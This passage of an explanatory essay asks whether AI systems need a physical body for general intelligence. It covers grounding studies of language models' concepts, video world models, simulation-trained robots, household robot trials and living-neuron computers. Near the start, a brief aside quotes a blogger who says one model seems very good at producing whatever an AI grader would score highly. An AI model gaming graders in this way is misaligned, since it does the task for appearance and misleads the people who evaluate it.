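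Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, tested Fable 5.2 on a range of odd jobs in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). In one, he asked it to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, which nobody had published instructions for, as far as he could tell. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colour of each key and read the joystick, and wrote six playable games on its first try. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, on a definition that covers intellectual work at a computer and leaves out the physical world. He thinks it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors.

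In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had almost the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a datacentre.

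A body would not obviously help with any of this. Someone who has never moved could still make a second attempt, or notice that a colleague's chart was better. People may learn what matters by living with the consequences of their choices, as a defender of embodiment could argue, but at least part of the trouble has a more ordinary explanation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems yet often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would score highly. If so, the fault lies in what its developers rewarded during training.

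### Learning on the job

People usually get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it uses the same network for its hundredth task as for its first. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

Notes and saved files can make up for some of this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated over 1,000 AI agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code, producing an operating system that runs on a laptop. An engineer who had done the same would also start the next operating system with more skill, whereas the model would start it with only the files that somebody had kept.

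Developers can exploit the lack of memory. Forecasting companies give a bot a snapshot of the information available at some past date, ask it about events that have since happened, change its instructions and ask again. This wouldn't work with human forecasters, who would remember the answers. But the developers do much of the learning, and they pass it on to the bot as better instructions.

Continual learning is probably the clearest gap between current models and AGI in the cognitive sense. A body alone would not provide it, because a robot whose weights never changed would not learn from using its body.

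### What text teaches about things

Kim and colleagues doubt that models trained on text understand concepts such as colour the way blind people do. Several research groups have examined the models' concepts directly.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied LLaMA3-70B, a model that learned only by predicting text. They gave it descriptions and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With one worked example to show the format, it gave the exact word 80% of the time, and with 24 examples 89%. To check whether it was copying, they included an example that paired the description being tested with a wrong label. The model repeated the wrong label when that was the only example, but increasingly gave the right word as they added correct examples for other concepts.

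Researchers used the numbers inside LLaMA to measure how similarly the network represents two concepts. These similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. In a harder test, people had picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. LLaMA's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the older method and 33% for guessing. A system that has never seen anything therefore recovers part of how people group things by sight, though far from all of it.

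Text also carries some information about colour and space. People write that orange is between red and yellow, and somebody with enough railway timetables could draw a rough map of a country without visiting it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found such information in language models. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' representations of colour words partly matched the arrangement of colours in human vision, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity.

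Neither example shows that a model can use the map. A person who knows roughly where two towns are may not be able to picture the road between them, and recovering coordinates is much easier than a spatial task such as packing a car boot.

### Where text runs out

The most detailed comparison of people's and models' concepts covers about 4,442 words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares existing ratings from thousands of people with those of four language models given the same words and instructions. Seven of the ratings were not directly about the body, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through each of several senses, including sight, smell and sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience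 it through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

People disagree about such things, so the researchers compared a model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. They counted the cases in which they found no sign that the model agreed less:

| Kind of rating | Example for "flower" | Model did as well as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 cases |
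| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 cases |
| Motor | How much do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 20 cases |

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in the ratings most closely tied to vision. How closely a rating was tied to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Some of the gain spread to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images, but the pattern is consistent with images helping.

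GPT-4 did better than the averages suggest, accounting for all six of the sensory and motor successes in the table. For sight, touch and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with each other. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows more about hands than people do, because a model that has learned from many people's writing probably gives something like an average answer, and an average is usually closer to any one person than another person is. Still, it shows that a model without a body, even one from 2023, could give human-like answers about some bodily experience.

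GPT-4 was least human-like in its overall pattern of movement ratings. The researchers compared words by their combined ratings, so that "pasta" would come out closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even though all three have a smell. On this measure, the two OpenAI models were nearly as human-like on the senses as on the non-bodily ratings but much less so on movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about the movements involved in ordinary things, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. If the first explanation is right, more data of the right kind would close the gap, and the data would not have to come from the model's own body.

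A follow-up supports the first explanation to some extent. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was poor at such ratings, trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, and tested it on a separate set. The similarity between its overall pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but this version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

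Before training on the English ratings, for example, the model gave the word "shouter" a flat profile, with no sense or body part standing out. Afterward, it gave high scores for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do. Training on other words can teach a model this only if it already represents how "shouter" is related to them, so the model probably already had some of the bodily knowledge but was not using it. However, ratings for taste improved much less than most others, and when the researchers trained the model with questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. The model may have learned to do one task more than it learned to understand the body better.

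### The grounding gap

Chlapanis and colleagues found a larger gap for abstract words such as "justice" and "theory", where one might not expect it. They repeated an experiment in which people list whatever comes to mind for a word. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The researchers asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four such properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into physical experiences, emotions and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words.

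For each word, the researchers then compared how the models' and people's answers were divided among the four categories. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas those of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 words and different categories, the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

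Compared with people, the models mentioned emotions and inner states much less often and relied more on word associations. They mentioned physical experiences about as often as people did, though not for the same words.

The gap shrank when the researchers asked the same models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 aspects, including colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people, and this time larger models did better. The models evidently encode a good deal about which words people connect with feelings, but they do not express it unprompted as people do.

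### How far the weakness extends

On one reading of these studies, the gaps are confined to concepts that involve the body, mostly movement. The 2025 study of 4,442 words and the results in mathematics and forecasting fit this reading well. If so, an AI in a datacentre, without a body, would be poor at describing how a handstand feels but could still match people at nearly all mental work, which would be enough for AGI in the cognitive sense.

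The other reading is that the models lack something broader, which is easiest to measure in the bodily ratings. The abstract words support this, because the models treated "justice" differently from people even though it has no smell and involves no particular muscles. Scale did not help. Epoch's graders saw a possibly related problem when models had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. In both cases the models had the relevant information but did not judge what was important as people would.

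The evidence favours the first reading for the information models contain and the second for how they use it. Models answer direct questions about the body fairly well, and they improve with images, greater size and a few thousand corrections. Their selection of what is worth mentioning has improved less reliably, and this weakness clearly extends beyond bodily concepts.

It is much less clear that models leave out feelings because they lack a body. Developers train models to give useful answers, so a model may respond to "justice" with courts and fairness because users would normally want those. A robot body would not obviously help either, since the models left out feelings more than physical experiences, and cameras and mechanical hands do not supply feelings. If human judgement depends on emotion, and emotion depends on hunger, fear and a beating heart, what the models lack would be closer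 to the living, vulnerable body that Ororbia wants machines to have than to the ability to pick things up. Nobody has shown that judgement depends on the body in this way, and a system might learn good judgement from people's corrections instead.

Movement may be a smaller obstacle than it seemed. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

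All of these models got their grounding from data produced by people with bodies, so their success can't show that intelligence could have arisen in a world without bodies. But developers of a neuromorphic datacentre wouldn't be working in such a world. They could use the same text, images and video as everyone else, and people will keep producing more.

But borrowed experience contains only what somebody recorded, and people seldom write down how firmly to hold an egg, or how they knew from a colleague's tone that a meeting had gone badly. Some of this appears in video, and a model can ask people about the rest, but people often can't explain how they do such things. How much this limits a system that has to match people at mental work depends on how much of that work requires such knowledge. Forecasting has turned out to require less of it than one forecaster expected. The work of Epoch's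 employees may require more, though it involves no more physical skill than forecasting.

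## Whether simulated or recorded interaction can replace a physical body

An AI system in a datacentre can learn some of what people never write down by training on video, practising in simulation or controlling a remote robot. Robotics researchers have tried all three, so there is evidence on how far each can replace a physical body.

### What a model can learn from video

LeCun's remedy for the limits of text is a world model, which predicts the next state of a scene. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one at Meta, with LeCun on the team. They started with more than a million hours of internet video, which would take about 114 years to watch, and gave the model no captions or labels. Training repeats these steps:

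1. A program cuts a short clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides many of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that describe them.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, guesses the numbers that would describe the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the right answers, and the training program adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

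Because the model predicts descriptions instead of pixels, the encoder can leave out the exact position of every leaf on a tree and keep the path of a thrown ball. The encoder could also make every prediction correct by giving all clips the same description, but that description would contain no information about any clip. The slowly changing copy helps to prevent this.

At this point the model had learned only from watching video, so it could fill in missing parts of a scene but could not predict the result of an action. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and the position of its gripper in each frame. Given a frame and a movement, such as five centimetres to the left, this predictor learned to describe the next frame. The team used about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data.

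To give the robot a task, an engineer supplies a picture of the desired result, such as a cup in the gripper. The planning program draws 800 random movements, and the model predicts the scene after each one. The program keeps the movements whose predicted scenes come closest to the picture and draws 800 more like them, repeating the process for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds on one GPU, compared with four minutes for a model that had to generate video of each possible future.

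The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data. When the arm only had to reach a position, it always succeeded. With objects, it did much better than Octo, a system that had learned from more than a million recorded robot movements and then from the whole collection that supplied V-JEPA 2's 62 hours:

| Task | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box | Octo, cup | Octo, box |
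|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% | 75% | 15% | 70% |
| Pick it up and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 65% | 15% | 10% |

Watching therefore seems able to replace most, but not all, of the physical experience a robot needs for simple handling. The engineers also gave the robot pictures of two intermediate steps for picking up and putting down, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Errors build up over a long plan, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The model also predicts only one next state, although a nudged glass might either slide or tip over. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, mentions a version that can represent several possible outcomes, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

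*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) describes a successor to V-JEPA 2. It combines a newer version of the video encoder with predictors of up to 8 billion weights, trained on 6,692 hours of movement by 12 kinds of robot, some of it simulated. That is over 100 times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 had, but less than half the waking hours of the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50% and moved one to a new place in 27%. The last result is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the test was harder because the robot saw a picture only of the finished task.

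Models gained new abilities in a consistent order as training runs grew. In simulated kitchens, they learned to move an arm to a chosen position after about 10²⁰ training calculations, and to do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They began to find a way round an obstacle at about 10²¹. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² calculations could push an object towards a target. On the real arm, only models with at least 2 billion weights reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

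Zholus and colleagues also fitted a rule for how the prediction error changes with C, the number of calculations used in training:

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, and the other letters are constants. E was 0.218 for recordings of a real arm. By this formula, the rest of the error falls from roughly 0.04 at 10²¹ calculations to about 0.005 in the largest run, so more computing power would help little with the same data and training method. The team lowered E by training the models to predict further ahead, and more varied data might lower it again. A datacentre that learns about handling objects will probably run short of suitable recordings before it runs short of chips.

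Video of people may not fully replace those recordings. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that adding human data improved a robot's performance only when its model had already learned from a large and varied set of robot data. A plausible reason is that the model first has to learn how a gripper's movements correspond to a hand's.

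### Practice in a simulated world

A physics simulator stores the position, speed and mass of every object in a simulated world, and calculates in tiny time steps how forces move the objects. A neural network controls the joints of a simulated robot, and training makes rewarded behaviour, such as staying upright, more common. The simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, and many copies can train at once.

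The robot company Figure trained the balance controller of its Helix 02 humanoids entirely in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. If each environment ran in real time, an hour of training would contain about 23 years of practice. The controller then transferred directly to real robots.

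It could do so partly because Figure made the simulated environments differ from one another, a method called domain randomization. Suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram object between two fingers. The object weighs 4.9 newtons, and only friction stops it from falling, so the robot needs at least this much force:

squeeze per finger = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

The friction coefficient measures how well two surfaces grip each other. If the simulator always sets it to 0.5, the controller learns that a squeeze of 4.9 newtons is enough. A real object with a coefficient of 0.3 needs 8.2 newtons, so the robot drops it. If the simulator instead varies the coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8, the controller has to learn either to always squeeze with at least 8.2 newtons or to detect slipping and tighten its grip. The real object's coefficient is then within the range the controller trained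 on.

A robot can stop an object from slipping by gripping it firmly, but a grip that suits a block of wood doesn't suit an egg. It can instead adjust its grip when the object slips, but only if it can see or feel the slip. Human skin also detects temperature, texture and wetness, according to Danica Kragic, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, quoted in Knowable Magazine. A simulator can't train a robot to use signals that its programmers haven't modelled, and the feel of a surface is much harder to model than its shape.

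Contact is also difficult to simulate because it is abrupt. An arm moving through empty air a millimetre off course ends up a millimetre off, but a key a millimetre off course hits the lock and stops. Soft objects are harder still because they change shape as the robot touches them. Programmers often simulate cloth as a grid of small masses connected by springs, which captures its stretchiness but misses much of how real clothes behave. Researchers call such differences between simulation and reality the reality gap.

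Some difficulties appear even in simulation. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall and completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they managed to move a box, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers around it.

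In a separate test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once. They had certainly read that dishes break, so the problem was controlling the hand. Better tools might supply some of that control. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve gave it software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of four minutes.

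### Steering a robot from a datacentre

Zholus and colleagues connected their robot arm directly to a cluster of GPUs, which searched for the arm's next movements. This planning took several seconds, which is much too slow for catching a cup, though acceptable for moving one.

Faster chips could remove some of that delay, but distance sets a limit. Figure's balance controller sends commands a thousand times a second. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a datacentre more than 100 kilometres away could not reply within a millisecond even if it computed the answer instantly. The controller therefore has to be in the robot or close to it.

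Animals have a similar arrangement. The spinal cord reacts within milliseconds, while the cortex plans over much longer periods, and Fellous and colleagues suggest that robots should copy these layers. A datacentre could then plan for robots that keep their own reflexes. Neuromorphic chips would probably be more useful in the robots, where quick reactions matter most and power comes from a battery, than in the datacentre. The datacentre would still receive only the data the robots sent back, so it could not learn from sensory data that their reflexes used and then discarded.

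### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Homes are a demanding test for robots because no two are alike, and a robot that has learned to make one bed may fail to make another. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that laundry folding and tidying were close to real use. In their view, robots were unreliable at most other household tasks or had shown only fragments of them. Developers rarely showed that a skill carried over to new objects and rooms, and robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

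Robots have since improved quickly, though unevenly:

| System | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-2, from the company Sunday (July 2026) | Folding clothes in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% of 785 attempts |
| Helix 2.5, from Figure (September 2026) | Tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of 420 attempts |
| π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence | Folding T-shirts with a type of arm that had supplied no folding data | 80% |

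The best result is for one chore, folding clothes. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) covers nine types of garment, but not socks or underwear. The robot took a median of two minutes and 13 seconds to fold each item and could carry on when clothes fell to the floor.

Sunday's robot got most of its skill from human bodies. People wore gloves that recorded what their hands did, and the company converted the recordings so that they looked as though a robot had made them. To measure the effect of this data, Sunday trained the robot at company premises with different amounts of it, then tested the robot in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, with 50 attempts per test. With no human data, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in familiar surroundings but only 14% in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar surroundings, its success rate rose to 90% with an eighth of the data and 100% with all of it.

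Sunday also showed each of four copies of the model one demonstration of a different way to fold. Each copy could then use its new technique on a garment it had not practised with. Paton thinks machines will learn from few examples if they face the demands that animals faced. The ACT-2 result suggests that enough recordings of people's movements can teach some of this ability, at least within one kind of task.

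Figure set its robots more varied chores. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a robot had to finish the whole task, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety. Tidying a living room meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. The toys, towels and bedding were all new to the robot. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the system that had learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system that had not.

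Figure collects these recordings through an app. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that people have uploaded over 16 million videos and that each day's uploads contain 4.9 years of human work. The robots need much less data of their own. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, says that Helix 2.5 used half as much task-specific data to match the success rate that the previous version had achieved in a single familiar place. Rivière and Denain describe results in which Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of robot data for most of a set of very difficult tasks, such as turning a key, and averaged about 52%.

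It is not always clear how unfamiliar a "new" task is. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a robot that failed to put a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own but succeeded when a person coached it step by step. Physical Intelligence found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data, but an outside collection it also used shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside.

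Language models that learned mainly from text, code and images now rank above dedicated robot systems on robot-control benchmarks, which is difficult to explain if understanding the physical world requires growing up in a body. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many of these benchmarks, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the first two places. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of tasks in November 2026, compared with 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the leading models are slow and expensive.

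### Simulated flies and neurons in a dish

Neuroscientists use simulation to give artificial nervous systems a body. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025) describes a virtual fly built from microscope images and artificial networks trained to make it walk and fly as real flies had done in recordings. Those networks did not copy the fly's own neurons. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen et al., 2024) describes a simulated fly with eyes connected to a network whose wiring is based on the fly's visual system. The fly used that network's output to steer and could follow another simulated fly. Each turn changed what its eyes saw next, so the simulation ran in a closed loop.

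Connecting a whole brain to a simulated body is harder. The fly connectome that Sandia's researchers ran on Loihi 2 has about 140,000 neurons but lacks the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings. A newer map includes the cord, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how hard each muscle pulls, so researchers have to estimate such values or find them by training. If the simulated fly then walks well, it can be difficult to tell how much of its skill comes from the wiring and how much from those values.

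Living neurons can also interact with a simulated world. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 neurons, from human stem cells or mouse embryos, on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. In this system, called DishBrain, electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular signal. When it missed, they received several seconds of random stimulation before the game restarted.

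Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable. Cultures that received this structured feedback kept the ball in play for longer as a session went on. Cultures without this feedback did not improve, although their situation was otherwise the same. To improve, the cells therefore needed feedback that depended on what they did. This fits Held's idea about the kittens, and also Ma and Narayanan's claim that an agent can get feedback from a digital world.

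DishBrain's neuron cultures improved only slightly at keeping a ball in play, and they still missed often. Other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the title of Kagan and colleagues' paper, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. The task is also far from reasoning, so DishBrain is better evidence about what makes neurons learn than about what makes a mind.

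Cortical Labs, which developed it, now sells the CL1, a computer that contains living neurons. On 6 August 2026 the company, the National University of Singapore's medical school and the datacentre operator DayOne showed a rack of 20 of these units in Singapore (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons*). Each unit holds about 800,000 neurons, so the rack has about 16 million. The neurons need replacing after about six months. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) compares the total to the number in a frog's brain. But neurons in different units can't grow connections to one another, so the rack holds 20 small networks, whereas a frog has one large network already matched to its body.

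The partners promote the rack as a way to save electricity. A full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, including the equipment that keeps the cells alive, or 50 to 60 millionths of a watt per neuron. Hala Point, at its maximum power, uses a little over two millionths of a watt per simulated neuron. These figures don't settle which is more efficient, because a living neuron does far more than a simulated one and the support equipment might not grow in proportion to the number of cells. Nobody has published benchmarks of how much useful computing the rack does. Its neurons contain the chemistry that Chirimuuta thinks silicon cannot feasibly reproduce, so the rack avoids her objection about materials, but the neurons still need something to learn and a way to learn it.

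### What would count as a body

Fellous and colleagues accept a simulated body, and they recommend simulating realistic bodies in realistic artificial worlds. For general intelligence they want an embodied agent to go on adapting, learning and remembering as well. Most of the systems so far meet only some of their conditions:

| System | Do its actions change what it senses? | Does its body have physical limits? | Does it keep learning? |
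|---|---|---|---|
| Model that studies recorded video | No | No body | Only during training |
| Language model with software tools | Yes | No body | Hardly, beyond saved notes |
| Robot arm run by V-JEPA 2 | Yes | Yes | Only during training |
| Simulated fly | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Usually only during training |
| DishBrain | Yes | Barely, since its body is a paddle | Yes, while the cells live |

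DishBrain comes closest to meeting all the conditions, yet it can do less than anything else in the table. This is consistent with the view that embodiment is necessary but not sufficient. It also means the conditions barely specify how much of a body an agent needs. If a paddle is enough, a datacentre could meet them with a modest simulator and a network that kept learning, and the embodiment hypothesis would hardly restrict what engineers can build. Otherwise, defenders of the hypothesis have to specify what else the body must have.

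Fellous and colleagues suggest several things a body might contribute. Signals in a real body take time to travel, so an animal has to act on predictions of where things will be. An agent that explores should be changed by its world as well as change it, and a sense of pain and pleasure might serve as the basis for artificial emotions. Programmers can add delays, damage and a pain signal to a simulation fairly easily. Someone who agrees with Ororbia would probably reply that a simulated injury is different, because a programmer can restore the agent from a saved copy, so it has nothing to lose. That objection concerns motivation, and it applies equally to a physical robot with backed-up software.

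A simulated world contains only what people have built into it. A real kitchen may have sticky drawers, a worn tap and cups that a child has moved, but a simulated kitchen has them only if somebody included them. World models that learn from video reduce this problem because they can pick up details that no programmer listed. But they make mistakes in situations that the videos don't cover, and a model that practises inside its own predictions can't discover those mistakes. It needs occasional new observations of the real world, though these can come from a camera or someone else's robot.

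### Questions that only the physical world can answer

A simulator can calculate what will happen if the coefficient of friction between a glove and a bottle is 0.3, but it can't test whether that value is correct, because it uses whatever value somebody gave it. The same is true of most open questions in biology and medicine. To predict whether a new compound damages the liver, a simulation would need either detailed knowledge of liver cells that nobody has yet or measurements of similar compounds, which may behave differently.

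AI may make this limit more noticeable, because it can propose hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month, and AI raises the number of ideas worth testing from ten a month to fifty. The backlog then grows by forty ideas a month, and experiments become the bottleneck.

A computer can check a mathematical proof without a physical experiment, which may be part of the reason AI has advanced so far in mathematics. In chemistry or medicine, an equally capable system has to wait for experiments. Even if a datacentre could reason a thousand times faster than a biologist, bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would not divide any faster, and a trial of a drug's effects over five years would still take five years.

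An AI without a body can still have experiments done by sending instructions to a human-staffed or automated laboratory and reading the results, much as the head of a large research group may direct experiments without doing the bench work. Human scientists also depend on experiments, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. The need for experiments therefore limits how quickly any AI can add to knowledge of the physical world, whether it runs on GPUs or neuromorphic chips, but it is a weak argument that a bodiless system could not match people at mental work.

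A system that reasons better can reduce the delay by choosing its experiments well. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds is active and a test can detect it in a mixture. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of the remaining compounds together each time takes at most ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real compounds can interfere with one another and real tests can give wrong results, so the saving is usually smaller. But a system that plans well could learn more from a few hundred hours in somebody else's laboratory than a careless one would from years in its own.
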